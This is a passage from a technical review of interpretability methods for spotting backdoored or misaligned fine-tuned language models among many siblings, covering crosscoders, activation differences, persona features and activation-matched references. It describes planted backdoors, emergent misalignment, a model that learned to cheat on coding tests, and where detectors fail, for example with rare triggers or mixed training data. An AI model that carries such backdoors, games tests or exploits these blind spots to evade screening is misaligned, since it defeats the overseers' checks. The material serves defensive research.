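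They got this result only after changing the method. In an ordinary crosscoder, exclusive latents fired about ten times as often as shared ones, frequently on unrelated texts. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues traced this to the dictionary's limited number of latents. The penalty counts a shared latent twice, once for each model, but the latent also reduces the error in both, so its net benefit is about twice that of an exclusive latent. When latents are scarce, the crosscoder therefore learns an exclusive latent only if it covers several concepts at once.

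They tested this explanation on artificial data where they knew the true features. The exclusive latents fired too often with 700 true features and 1,024 latents, but not with 450 true features and 4,096 latents. To fix the problem, they set aside about 10,000 of 250,000 latents as permanently shared. Each shared latent has the same decoder vector in both models and receives 10 to 20 per cent of the usual penalty. These latents represent much of what the models have in common, which leaves more of the other latents free to represent the differences.

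### When shared concepts look exclusive

More seriously, Minder and colleagues found that many of the latents a crosscoder classifies as exclusive to the fine-tuned model represent concepts that the base model also has. They identified two causes of these false alarms, which concern individual features rather than whole models.

In *complete shrinkage*, the penalty removes a weak concept from the base model's side. Suppose a concept has strength 1 in the chat model and strength s in the base. If the latent contributes v to the base model's reconstruction, that side of the loss is

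(s − v)² + λv,

which is smallest at v = s − λ/2, or at zero if that number is negative. With λ = 0.4 and s = 0.2, the best v is exactly 0. On the chat model's side the best value is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. The latent's relative norm is then 1, as if the base model lacked the concept, when in fact it has the concept at a fifth of the strength.

*Latent decoupling* can happen even when a concept is equally strong in both models. Suppose one shared latent fires at 3 and has a decoder vector of length 1 in each model. Its penalty is proportional to 3 × (1 + 1) = 6. The crosscoder could instead use two latents that both fire at 3, one exclusive to each model. The reconstruction would be identical and the penalty would still be 3 × (1 + 0) + 3 × (0 + 1) = 6, so the loss does not favour the accurate shared latent over the misleading exclusive ones.

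Minder and colleagues looked for such split pairs in their own 73,728-latent crosscoder for Gemma 2 2B and found 109. Each pair had one base-only and one chat-only latent that pointed in almost the same direction. In about 60 per cent of the pairs, the two latents fired mainly on different texts. Some of these pairs may reflect a real difference, because the two models appear to represent a concept in the same way but use it in different contexts. That difference could matter to a screener, but the chat-only latent does not represent a new concept.

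Their test for false exclusives, *Latent Scaling*, goes back to the original activations. For each latent, they take its firing strengths and its chat-model decoder vector, and find the multiple β that best fits the base model's activations:

βⱼᵇᵃˢᵉ = the β that minimises Σ ‖β fⱼ(x) dⱼᶜʰᵃᵗ − hᵇᵃˢᵉ(x)‖²,

where the sum is over all the tokens x in the sample. This has a direct solution,

βⱼᵇᵃˢᵉ = Σ fⱼ(x) (dⱼᶜʰᵃᵗ · hᵇᵃˢᵉ(x)) / (‖dⱼᶜʰᵃᵗ‖² Σ fⱼ(x)²).

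They compute the same quantity for the chat model and divide the base model's β by the chat model's. The ratio is near 0 if the base model lacks the concept and near 1 if both models have it equally. In the shrinkage example, the latent contributes 0.8 to the chat model's reconstruction, so β is 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 for the base model and 1/0.8 = 1.25 for the chat model. The ratio is 0.2, which is the concept's true strength in the base model relative to the chat model. In the decoupling example, the ratio is 1.

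Two variants of the ratio distinguish complete shrinkage from latent decoupling. One comes from fitting the latent to the part of the base activations that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct, which is where the concept remains after complete shrinkage. The other comes from fitting the latent to the reconstructed part, which contains the concept after latent decoupling because other latents have reconstructed it.

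To reduce both errors, Minder and colleagues replaced the L1 penalty with *BatchTopK*, which keeps only the strongest activations in each batch of tokens, an average of 100 per token here, and sets the rest to zero. This removes the penalty on long decoder vectors, which could shrink a weak one to zero. Splitting a shared concept across two latents now uses two of the limited activations instead of one, so training favours a single latent.

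They trained both kinds of crosscoder on five pairs of models. This table shows how many latents had a relative norm of at least 0.9, and how many of those Latent Scaling exposed as false, with a ratio above 0.6:

| Fine-tuned model | Exclusive latents, L1 | False | Exclusive latents, BatchTopK | False |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, chat | 3,176 | 2,132 (67%) | 134 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat | 2,442 | 1,210 (50%) | 97 | 13 |
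| Llama 3.2 1B, chat | 1,844 | 1,071 (58%) | 17 | 2 |
| Gemma 2 2B, medicine | 246 | 235 (96%) | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen 1.5B, reasoning | 59 | 58 (98%) | 0 | 0 |

A screener using the L1 crosscoder on the medical model would have had 246 apparently new concepts to investigate, but the base model already had at least 235 of them. A cut-off of 0.6 is also lenient, since a concept counts as exclusive even when the base model has it at half strength.

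On the Gemma chat model, 301 of the BatchTopK crosscoder's latents had a Latent Scaling ratio below 0.2, compared with 13 for the L1 crosscoder. Only 134 BatchTopK latents had a relative norm of at least 0.9, so a cut-off at that level would miss most of the 301. Ranking the latents is therefore safer than relying on a fixed cut-off.

Minder and colleagues also tested whether the exclusive latents affect what the chat model writes. They added the latents' contributions to the base model's activations, ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model, and measured how close the next-word predictions came to those of the unmodified chat model. For the first few words of a response, the half of the BatchTopK latents with the highest relative norms closed 50 per cent of the gap, and the other half closed 6 per cent. With the L1 crosscoder, the latents with the highest relative norms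 closed no more of the gap than the rest, and sometimes closed less. Ranking the L1 latents by Latent Scaling instead did identify the ones that closed more of it.

All the latents together closed only 59 per cent of the gap over full responses. The part of the activations that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct closed slightly more. The dictionary therefore misses much of what distinguishes the chat model, and it could miss a fault too.

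Some of the BatchTopK latents look relevant to safety. One fires on requests for harmful instructions, another on stereotypes about a group of people, and another when the user states something false. About 40 per cent of the exclusive latents fire mainly on the special markers that separate a user's turn from the model's. Kissane and colleagues had left out Gemma's markers, which often disrupted the base model, and this may partly explain why they found fewer exclusive latents. A company that compares chat models on plain text could also miss these differences.

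### Why a narrow fault is hard to find

In the table, BatchTopK made no errors on the medical and reasoning models because it reported no exclusive latents. Both models came from further training in one field, which is much closer to the company's situation than turning a base model into a chat model. Latent Scaling did find 13 latents with a ratio below 0.2 in the medical crosscoder, but none in the reasoning one.

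BatchTopK still favours shared concepts. Minder and colleagues give the example of a shared latent that reduces the error by 0.6 in each model and an exclusive latent that reduces it by 1.0 in one. If only one can be active, BatchTopK selects the shared latent because its total reduction is 1.2, even though the exclusive latent matters more to its own model. They tried giving each model its own quota of active latents. This produced more latents that appeared exclusive, but no more that genuinely were, and it increased decoupling.

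Because of this competition, the crosscoder is most likely to miss a narrow fault. Learning a feature that appears on one token in 10,000 reduces the total error very little, however much the feature changes the answer when it appears.

Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, try to correct this with three changes to a BatchTopK crosscoder. First, they reserve a fifth of the dictionary's latents for what the models share and the other four fifths for differences. The shared latents get more of the active slots on each token, because most of what happens in the two models is common to both. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) also modifies the crosscoder to find features exclusive to one model, but does so to compare models with different architectures.

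The second change is the *delta loss*, an extra term that applies to the difference between the two models' activations:

‖(hᴮ − hᴬ) − Σ fⱼ(dⱼᴮ − dⱼᴬ)‖²,

where the sum covers only the reserved latents. In the contract-drafting example, the activations on a triggered prompt were (2, 0) and (2, 3). Their difference is (0, 3), so the legal language has cancelled out and only the effect of the trigger remains. Because the shared latents do not count here, they cannot absorb the difference. Kassem and colleagues give this term a weight of just 0.005, since larger values made the ordinary reconstruction worse.

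The third change is *contrastive text*. They drew 200,000 prompts at random, had the base model answer half and the fine-tuned model answer the other half, and ran all the resulting text through both models. If the fine-tuned model tends to recommend risky investments, its answers will include such recommendations and give the crosscoder more examples of the behaviour than random web pages would. This doesn't require knowing the behaviour in advance. But a backdoored model answers ordinary prompts normally, so its answers to a random sample would probably contain nothing unusual.

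Kassem and colleagues tested the method on ten model organisms:

- Two models believed a false fact that researchers had planted, either that cakes should bake at 450°F or that Kansas voters had approved an abortion ban.
- One played a guessing game and kept the word "gold" secret.
- One had acquired a love of cats from training on number sequences.
- Six had learned from bad medical advice, risky financial advice or advice on extreme sports, and had become misaligned on other subjects too.

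None of the ten had a backdoor with a trigger.

For each model, the researchers took the three reserved latents with the highest relative norms. They read the texts on which each latent fired, then *steered* the model by adding the latent's direction to the activations or subtracting it while the model wrote. They counted a success if at least one latent matched the planted behaviour and steering with it could change that behaviour.

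Delta-Crosscoder succeeded on all ten, and the version with permanently shared latents succeeded on six. An ordinary BatchTopK crosscoder succeeded on four when allowed 400 active latents per token, and on four or five when allowed 200 (the paper gives both counts).

The cake latent was a clearer success than the cat latent. Adding the cake latent made a model bring up oven temperatures in unrelated conversations, and made the base model agree that 450°F was correct. The cat latent had weak and inconsistent effects unless someone asked about favourite animals. Adding it to the base model led to more talk of animals in general.

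By default, the crosscoder's training text included the suspect's fine-tuning data where available. A company would not have that data for a model it downloaded. Kassem and colleagues repeated the test without it for one of the false-fact models and for emergent misalignment (the spread from narrow bad advice to other subjects), and found the same kinds of latent.

### What happens with two harmless siblings

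Kassem and colleagues report a false-positive rate of 0 per cent for Delta-Crosscoder, compared with 40 per cent for the version with permanently shared latents and 60 per cent for ordinary BatchTopK. They count a "false positive" whenever a method finds no working latent in a model with a planted behaviour, which would normally be called a missed detection. The experiment could not have produced a false alarm about a clean model, because all ten models were altered.

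The closest they came to such a test was comparing two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They scored each latent by dividing the length of its decoder vector in one model by the sum of its lengths in both, so a perfectly shared latent scores 0.5. Every reserved latent scored between 0.492 and 0.506, and none affected the model's behaviour in the intended way. The method therefore found no false differences in this test. But identical copies have the same activations on every prompt, so the test does not show how the method would handle two clean contract drafters trained with different seeds, whose activations differ.

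This gap in the evidence matters because real signals can be small. In the repeat without fine-tuning data, the most extreme latent scored 52.5, apparently a percentage. A score of 0.525 means that the latent's vector is about 11 per cent longer in one model than in the other. The highest score for the identical copies, 0.506, means a difference of about 2 per cent. Both latents would count as shared under the cut-offs that Minder and colleagues use. Differences between seeds could plausibly exceed 11 per cent, and a clean model would then look as suspicious as an altered one.

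The other crosscoder studies do not give a false-positive rate for a group of similar models either, because none of them compared two harmless models that had learned the same task. Lindsey et al., Kissane et al. and Minder et al. compared models with fine-tuned versions of themselves, and Mishra-Sharma et al. added the comparison with a sleeper agent.

A company could measure one itself by training several clean contract drafters with different seeds, comparing each with the same reference, and recording the most extreme latent each time. This would take a lot of compute. Kassem and colleagues trained each crosscoder on about 200 million tokens, so comparing 199 models with one reference would take about 40 billion, and both models have to process every token. A crosscoder can also cover more than two models at once. Someone would also have to check the latents. In most of the ten altered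 models, only the first of the three candidates had any effect, so even a successful search mostly turns up latents that have none. A crosscoder therefore seems better suited to examining a few models already singled out by a score that takes less compute.

### Working from the difference alone

A screener can avoid much of the competition for space by training a sparse autoencoder directly on the difference between the two models' activations:

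fⱼ = ReLU(eⱼ · (hᴮ − hᴬ) + bⱼ),

with a single decoder that reconstructs hᴮ − hᴬ. Whatever the models have in common cancels before training starts, so the whole dictionary is available for what changed.

*Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) compares the difference autoencoder with a crosscoder on SmolLM2-360M, a small language model. The crosscoder takes 1,920 numbers per token as input, 960 from each model, while the difference autoencoder takes 960. This crosscoder's loss penalises how strongly the latents fire but not the lengths of their decoder vectors. It therefore lacks the term that pushes a latent's decoder vector for one model to zero, so this crosscoder differs from the one that Anthropic's researchers designed.

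Subtraction also discards information. A feature that rises from 0 to 3 and one that rises from 3 to 6 both give a difference of 3, so the autoencoder cannot distinguish a new concept from an old one that has become stronger. *Stage-Wise Model Diffing* (Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues) keeps more of this information by training an autoencoder on the original model, continuing its training on the fine-tuned one, and examining how the latents change.

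*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues, 2025) describes the simplest method, which needs no dictionary. The researchers run the original and fine-tuned models on 10,000 pieces of ordinary web text and average the difference in their activations at each of the first five tokens. To interpret each average, they use a tool called Patchscope, which inserts it into a prompt that leads the model to output the words it represents. They also steer the fine-tuned model with it and read what the model writes. They call the combination the *Activation Difference Lens*.

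The web text was unrelated to the fine-tuning, but the averages still revealed what the fine-tuning was about. For a model trained on false facts about baking, Patchscope produced words such as "Culinary". When a model trained on risky financial advice was steered and asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, it began recommending high-growth stocks.

The researchers then gave these results to an AI agent and asked it to work out what each of 33 model organisms had learned. With five further questions to the models, the agent identified the broad subject for 91 per cent of them. An agent that could only chat with the models did so for 39 per cent, using 50 questions. Kassem and colleagues found that Delta-Crosscoder's output was about as informative as the Lens's on most of the same kinds of model, but the Lens did better on the love of cats.

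These results probably make the task look easier than it is. The researchers think the traces are a form of overfitting. If every training example is about baking, the model can improve its predictions by always favoring baking-related text, even at the start of an unrelated web page. When the researchers removed this constant shift, the models did worse on their fine-tuning data, and two of the three tested did better on ordinary text.

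Mixing ordinary web text into the fine-tuning data largely removed the traces. Adding one ordinary document for every ten about the false fact weakened them considerably. With equal amounts of each, the agent could no longer reliably identify even the subject. Most of the models still learned the false fact fairly well, although a small Llama model did not. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no trace.

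With the Lens, the company would probably recognize a contract drafter, and it might also notice a model trained mostly on something else. A backdoor is harder to find because its examples may be a tiny share of the training data, and averaging over ordinary text dilutes any response to a rare trigger.

The same caution applies to Delta-Crosscoder, because its ten test models came from the same four kinds of narrow training. A plain average is enough to identify the subject of the training for most such models, so success on them is weak evidence that a crosscoder would find a small fault in a model with varied training.

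## Comparing features across many models at once

Suppose 50 of the company's 200 models draft contracts. A crosscoder trained on two of them can find features that only one of the two has, but the company wants to find a feature that only one of the 50 has. It could compare each of the 50 with the base model, compare every pair of them, or train a single crosscoder on all 50.

### What each comparison costs and shows

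For N models, the first option takes N training runs and the second takes N(N − 1)/2. The third takes one run, with N encoders and N decoders. The table assumes 200 million tokens of text per run, about as many as Kassem and colleagues used for a pair of models.

| Comparison | Training runs for 50 siblings | Tokens the models must process |
|---|---|---|
| Each sibling with the base | 50 | 20 billion |
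| Every pair of siblings | 1,225 | 490 billion |
| One crosscoder with 50 decoders | 1 | 10 billion |

If the company stores the activations, it has to run each model on the text only once, whichever option it chooses. But at 4,096 two-byte numbers per token, the activations of 50 models would fill about 80 terabytes. The single crosscoder would also be large. With 20,000 latents, its encoders and decoders would contain about 8.2 billion weights, as many as a mid-sized language model.

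Comparing each drafter with the base shows what that drafter gained in fine-tuning, including a fault that all 50 gained, but it doesn't directly show whether the gain is unusual. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, point out that latents with the same number in two crosscoders need not correspond, because each crosscoder learns its own dictionary. The company would have to match latents across 50 dictionaries, and a concept could be missing from one of them by chance.

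Comparing pairs of models doesn't require the base model. A backdoor feature in one drafter could appear in all 49 comparisons that involve it, whereas an accident of training probably would not. The matching problem still remains, and comparing two models can't reveal a fault they share.

A single crosscoder avoids the matching, because each latent has one firing strength and 50 decoder vectors:

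fⱼ = ReLU(Σᵢ eⱼⁱ · hⁱ + bⱼ),  ĥⁱ = Σⱼ fⱼdⱼⁱ + cⁱ,

where i runs over the models. Adding the base as a fifty-first model costs little more, and a fault common to all 50 drafters would then appear as a latent missing only from the base.

However, the bias towards shared features grows with the number of models. With 50 models, a shared latent that reduces the error by only 0.03 in each reduces the total by 1.5, so training favors it over a latent that reduces the error by 1.0 in a single model. The dictionary could fill up with minor details common to all the drafters, leaving no room for one drafter's backdoor.

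### An outlier score from five decoders

Suppose a crosscoder trained on five drafters has learned these three latents. The numbers are invented decoder lengths.

| Latent | M1 | M2 | M3 | M4 | M5 | Largest share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal language | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.02 | 0.99 | 1.01 | 0.20 |
| A | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| B | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.88 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.81 |

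The last column shows the largest *model attribution score*, which Shi and colleagues define as one model's decoder length divided by the sum of all the models' decoder lengths. They measure length as the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries. An equal split among five models gives each a score of 0.2.

The share depends on the size of the group. If 49 models had a length of 0.05 on latent A and one had 0.90, that model's share would be only 0.27. Outliers can also mask each other. If M4 had a length of 0.90 as well, it and M5 would each have a share of only 0.46.

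The median-based score used earlier for distances is less sensitive to both. On latent A the median length is 0.05 and the median absolute deviation is 0.01, so M5 scores

(0.90 − 0.05) / (1.4826 × 0.01) ≈ 57.

We could then give each model its highest score on any latent. M5 gets 57 and M3, because of latent B, gets 56.

Suppose latent A fires on a backdoor trigger, while latent B fires on clauses about rent, because M3 drafts leases and the others draft employment contracts. M3 is harmless, but the decoder lengths don't distinguish it from M5. To tell them apart, someone has to read the texts on which the two latents fire and know what M3 is for. With 50 models, that means reading the texts for at least 50 latents, the highest-scoring one for each model.

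Chance will also produce some high scores. A crosscoder with 20,000 latents and 50 decoders has a million decoder lengths, and when a latent's decoder lengths are nearly equal across the sibling models, a trivial difference can be many times the usual spread.

Even the training method can make a harmless model stand out. Shi and colleagues trained two models from the same base on identical mathematical data, one by supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate worked solutions, and the other by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct final answers. In a crosscoder covering all three models, many latents were largely specific to the supervised model, and far fewer were largely specific to the reinforcement-learning model. Some of these latents may be artefacts, since the crosscoder used the L1 penalty. Still, one supervised model in a group trained by reinforcement learning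 could easily get the highest score without having a fault.

### Changes that decoder lengths miss

A model's behaviour can also change without the model gaining any latents of its own. In *Understanding On-Policy Distillation*, Yu, Ye and colleagues (2026) studied training in which a student model writes answers and a stronger teacher scores every token. For each of three teachers, they trained a BatchTopK crosscoder on the student before training, the student after training and the teacher. No latent had more than half of its decoder length in the trained student, whereas 42 latents did in one teacher and 30 in another. Training had changed how often the student used some features it already had. With one teacher, a latent that fires on the word "Wait" fired 35 per cent less often after training, almost exactly matching the teacher's rate.

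An ordinary crosscoder cannot easily measure such a change, because all the models contribute to the same firing strength. Looking at one model's encoder alone does not help either, because the student's activations before and after training differed by only 7 to 12 per cent of their size. When the two inputs h₁ and h₂ are nearly equal, W₁h₁ + W₂h₂ is nearly (W₁ + W₂)h₁, so training the crosscoder determines the sum of the two encoders but leaves their difference close to its random starting value.

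Yu and colleagues therefore put the same student's activations into both student slots and keep the teacher's input fixed. This *swap readout*, as they call it, cancels the undetermined difference, so they can count how often each latent fires in each version of the student. It also reconstructed the activations of student checkpoints that the crosscoder was not trained on.

For the contract drafters, a company could put each sibling's activations into all 50 slots in turn and compare how often each latent fires. It might also train the crosscoder on ten siblings and use it to analyze the other 40, which would save most of the training compute. Nobody has tested this on a population, and a dictionary learned from ten clean siblings might have no latent for a trigger that only the eleventh responds to.

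### Dictionaries that span several models

Researchers have trained dictionaries on more than two models, mostly to find what the models have in common. In *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025) trained one dictionary on three image models: DINOv2, SigLIP and ViT. At each training step, they picked one model at random, encoded its activations with its own encoder, and used the resulting latents to reconstruct the activations of all three. The dictionary had 6,144 latents and took about three days to train on one graphics card.

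To measure how widely the models share a latent, they use *firing entropy*. If pᵢ is the share of the latent's firings that occur in model i, out of M models, then

entropy = −(p₁ ln p₁ + … + p_M ln p_M) / ln M.

With three models, a latent that fires equally often in all of them scores 1, one that fires equally often in only two scores 0.63, and one that fires in a single model scores 0. More than 1,000 latents scored at or near 1, a second group scored around 0.6, and few scored below 0.2.

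Low entropy could help identify an odd model without labels, but it works better for features a model has gained than for features it has lost. If one model in a group of 50 has lost a feature that the other 49 use equally, the feature scores 0.995, almost the same as if all 50 used it. A model that has stopped refusing harmful requests might therefore go unnoticed.

DINOv2 was the least typical of the three models. On average, when a latent fired for DINOv2, it also fired for both other models 27 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for ViT and 34 per cent for SigLIP. The latents that fired only for DINOv2 responded to converging perspective lines, tilted scenes and the corners of boxes. Thasarathan and colleagues attribute them to DINOv2's training, which rewards consistency across different views of an image. Screening for the least typical model would therefore have flagged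 DINOv2, even though nothing is wrong with it.

This design also makes it hard to learn a latent that is exclusive to one model. Such a latent helps only when training draws that model, which in a group of 50 would be one step in 50. Thasarathan and colleagues note that their training naturally favours concepts that all the models represent well.

*Learning a Unified Cross-Model Semantic Dictionary via Gated Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (Zhu and Luo, 2026) gives each model a private dictionary alongside a shared one, and tests the method on up to four image models. For three models, the shared dictionary alone accounted for 54 per cent of the variation in the activations, and adding the private ones raised this to 60 per cent. A private dictionary seems a natural place to look for a fault, but when the four models have different architectures, it would mostly contain the effects of architecture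 and training.

Larger groups are technically possible. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) trains crosscoders on 32 checkpoints of a single language model, using weights instead of activations. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) also covers several checkpoints of one training run, and *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) describes the method for a model that learns a series of tasks. In all three papers, the group consists of successive stages of one model, so a difference between members is normally something the model learned or forgot during training.

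### Reserving latents for each model

In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken counter the bias towards shared features by dividing the dictionary in advance. In their *Dedicated Feature Crosscoder*, some latents belong only to model A, some only to model B, and the rest to both. An A-only latent has a decoder vector of exactly zero in B, so reconstruction errors in B cannot make it shared.

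Jiralerspong and Bricken first tested this on artificial data with 2,048 known concepts, 102 of them exclusive to one model or the other. The dedicated version found more of the exclusive concepts than an ordinary crosscoder, particularly when the dictionary was too small for all the concepts, but it usually also produced more false positives. They consider this worthwhile in a safety audit, where missing a feature is worse than checking a spurious one. The extra false positives are easier to accept when comparing one pair of models than when comparing 50 similar models, because each model would have its own list of spurious features.

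They then compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B. One of the latents reserved for Qwen represented alignment with the Chinese Communist Party, and one of those reserved for Llama represented American exceptionalism. Strengthening the Party latent made Qwen produce propaganda-like answers about Tiananmen Square, and weakening it made the answers more truthful. An ordinary crosscoder found only a version of the Party latent that was less exclusive to Qwen. In a second comparison, they unexpectedly found a latent in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B that controlled refusals on copyright grounds.

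To check that a latent was exclusive to one model, they trained a linear map between the two models' activations, used it to translate the latent's direction into the other model, and steered both models. Another language model rated how similar the effects were. All the main latents scored 5 out of 5 for exclusivity.

Most of the reserved latents, however, did not correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour. The design marks 5 per cent of the dictionary's 131,072 latents, or about 6,550, as exclusive even if the two models are identical. Across three training runs with different random seeds, the broad Party latent appeared every time, but the American one appeared only twice.

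The method would be hard to extend to 50 siblings. Reserving 5 per cent of the dictionary for each would require 250 per cent of it, so each share would have to be much smaller. With shares of 1 and 3 per cent, the researchers missed some of the narrower political latents. In preliminary comparisons of a base model with its fine-tune, they also had trouble with "mirror features", apparently near-copies of the same concepts on both sides. Siblings resemble each other at least as closely, so the same problem could arise with them.

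In *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature*, Shportko, Bhokare and colleagues (2026) applied the method to a fine-tuned model. They trained 36 dedicated and 12 ordinary crosscoders on Qwen2.5-3B and a version that had learned to call software tools. Steering with one reserved latent raised the share of correct tool choices by 65 percentage points, while an ordinary crosscoder needed 33 latents to gain 70 points. But some of the new ability had evidently leaked into the shared latents. When the researchers replaced the base model's activations with a crosscoder's reconstruction, the base model went from choosing no correct tools to choosing 6.8 per cent correctly, on average over the 48 crosscoders.

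### Features learned from a known fault

The best results on whole groups of language models come instead from finding a feature in models known to be bad and then looking for it in others.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, studied GPT-4o models that became broadly malicious after training on bad advice or insecure code. They wrote 26 training sets: good, obviously bad and subtly bad advice for each of eight fields, such as health and car maintenance, plus one set of secure code and one of insecure code. They fine-tuned models on each set with three seeds. The models trained on good advice or secure code are unusually good controls because they specialised in the same subjects without becoming misaligned.

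The researchers used one sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million latents, trained on GPT-4o's activations on pretraining text, rather than a crosscoder. They ran every fine-tuned model's activations through this autoencoder, so they didn't have to match latents between models or do new training to add a model. They ran 44 prompts that tend to bring out misalignment, such as a question about what the model would do as ruler of the world, and ranked the latents by how much their activation rose on average in nine misaligned models. They then steered GPT-4o with the top 1,000 latents and kept the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment.

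The strongest, latent 10, activates on the speech of morally questionable characters, and the researchers call it the "toxic persona". Its rise after fine-tuning perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones in the fields they examined. Harmless specialisation did not activate it, an advantage that no label-free score described so far has been shown to have. The test was not fully independent, because the researchers had used nine of the misaligned models to rank the latents.

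The latent also gave early warning, becoming noticeably more active when only 5 per cent of the training examples were bad and the misalignment score was still zero. That score rose above zero only when 25 per cent of the health advice or 75 per cent of the code was bad. The latent was also more active in a model that had learned to cheat on coding problems, even though that model scored zero on the main misalignment test.

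*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér et al., 2026) found related features in four open-weight models, including some for jailbreak personas, sarcasm and deception. Steering an aligned model with a single feature caused it to give misaligned answers up to 62 per cent of the time.

Both results depend on knowing what the fault is. Wang and colleagues already had misaligned models to study, prompts that brought out the misalignment and a grader that could detect it. When they ranked the 2.1 million latents using only the fine-tuning data, without those prompts, the toxic persona latent and three sarcasm latents still came in the top 100. A company could inspect 100 latents per model, but it wouldn't have the fine-tuning data for a downloaded model and would still have to work out which latents mattered.

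In *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) looked for features common to different backdoors. For each of three backdoors, they ran the same triggered prompts through clean and backdoored versions of Qwen3-8B and listed the ten latents that changed most. One backdoor made the model obey harmful requests, one made it insert a fixed message, and one locked it behind a password. Five latents appeared in at least two of the lists.

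The researchers then tested these latents on four backdoors that they had not used to choose them. Suppressing one latent cut the attack success rate by 96 per cent for a backdoor that misclassified film reviews and by 79 per cent for one that gave unsafe advice when the prompt named a certain country. It cut the rate by 42 per cent for a backdoor made by editing the weights directly.

They also trained a classifier on the harmful-requests backdoor and applied it to other backdoors in six models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families. Its average AUC ranged from 0.60 for Llama-3.1-8B to 0.81 for Gemma-3-12B. The best single latent reached 0.70 to 0.87, but identifying it requires the correct labels.

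These AUCs measure how well the classifier separates triggered prompts from clean ones inside a backdoored model, not how well it separates bad models from clean ones. For each backdoor, the test used 100 triggered prompts and the same 100 with the trigger removed. This controls for the prompt's subject, but a latent could also respond to an odd phrase in a clean model. A company that doesn't know the trigger could not make the triggered prompts.

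Not all backdoors use the shared latents. Mahmoud and colleagues trained a model to associate the year 2027 with Israel, and the association spread to unrelated questions. The five shared latents neither responded strongly to this backdoor nor reliably suppressed it. Two other latents, both specific to Hebrew text and Israel, controlled it. Someone who checked 50 sibling models for the five shared latents would probably have missed this backdoor.

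### An experiment nobody seems to have run

None of these studies tests whether matching features without labels can find one bad model among many closely related benign ones. Such an experiment may not exist yet, although adapters make it practical.

Researchers could fine-tune 50 models to draft contracts, starting from one base model and using the same recipe but different seeds and samples of contracts. A few would specialise, for instance in leases. One would be given a backdoor by poisoning perhaps 1 per cent of its training data, and another would be trained on the same trigger paired with normal answers. A second team, not knowing which model was which or what the fault was, would train one crosscoder on all 50 and rank the models by their outlier scores. The team should do this twice, once with text that happens to contain the trigger and once without.

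Random guessing would rank the bad model first about once in 50 tries. If the researchers built 20 such groups, the chance of ranking the bad model first in three or more by luck would be less than 1 per cent, so they could detect even a modest ability to find it. They would also need some groups with no bad model, to learn how high the top score can be when every model is clean. Running a weight score and a plain activation comparison on the same groups would show whether the crosscoder was worth training.

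## Finding the prompts on which a model departs from a matched reference

A crosscoder can learn a feature for a trigger only if the trigger occurs in its training text. *Activation-matched finetuning*, proposed by Haselhorst and colleagues, instead relies on the trigger being absent from the training prompts. The screener trains a clean model to copy the suspect on ordinary prompts, then looks for other prompts on which the copy fails to match the suspect. The method scores each prompt separately, so the effect of a rare trigger isn't averaged away as it is with CKA.

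### Training a copy without the hidden behaviour

The screener needs a public model that seems clean, ideally the suspect's own base, and about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Haselhorst and colleagues took theirs from WildChat, a collection of real conversations between people and chatbots. The screener runs the suspect on these prompts, stores its activations at every layer, and fine-tunes the clean model to produce the same activations. This takes no labels and no guess about the fault. If hₗˢ(x) is the suspect's activation at layer l on prompt x, and hₗʳ(x) is the clean model's, training minimises

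(1/N) Σₓ Σₗ ‖hₗʳ(x) − hₗˢ(x)‖²,

where x runs over the N prompts. Activations tend to grow from layer to layer, so the researchers also divide each layer's term by the squared size of the suspect's activation there, which stops the last layers from dominating. They match all the tokens of a prompt during training, but afterwards score only the last one, just before the model begins its answer.

The result is a *matched reference*. On a new prompt, the gap that remains gives two scores:

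distance score = Σₗ ‖hₗʳ(x) − hₗˢ(x)‖,

cosine score = Σₗ [1 − cos(hₗʳ(x), hₗˢ(x))].

The backdoored contract drafter from the crosscoder example can illustrate both scores if we simplify it to one layer and two dimensions. On an ordinary contract, its activations are (2, 0) and the matched reference's are (2, 0.1), so the distance score is 0.1 and the cosine score is 0.001. When the trigger appears, the suspect's activations change to (2, 3). The reference was never required to reproduce this change, so its activations stay near (2, 0.1), and the scores rise to 2.9 and 0.40. The cosine score increases by a larger factor because, for small angles, it is roughly proportional to the square of the angle.

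Prompts that resemble the trigger also produce a gap between the suspect and the reference, so the method can help someone who doesn't know the exact trigger. The post *you can catch sleeper agents by teaching another model to* explains that a model with a well-hidden backdoor has to behave normally on everything except the trigger. The suspect must therefore compute whether a similar prompt is the trigger, even when it ends up answering normally, and the reference has never learned that computation.

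Their own backdoors were likely to show this effect. About 5 per cent of the training examples contained the trigger, and roughly as many were near misses with ordinary answers, which taught the models to tell the two apart. An attacker who left out the near misses might produce a backdoor that behaves differently on prompts similar to the trigger, probably by firing on them too.

### The test on twelve models

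Haselhorst and colleagues tested the method on twelve suspects with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They made four of the backdoors themselves, in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct:

- One model quotes Voldemort when a user expresses obsessive love of Harry Potter.
- One makes sexist remarks in reply to openly racist prompts.
- One turns romantic when a user is in acute distress.
- One favours economic redistribution, but only if the user both claims a federal government job and asks for a policy position.

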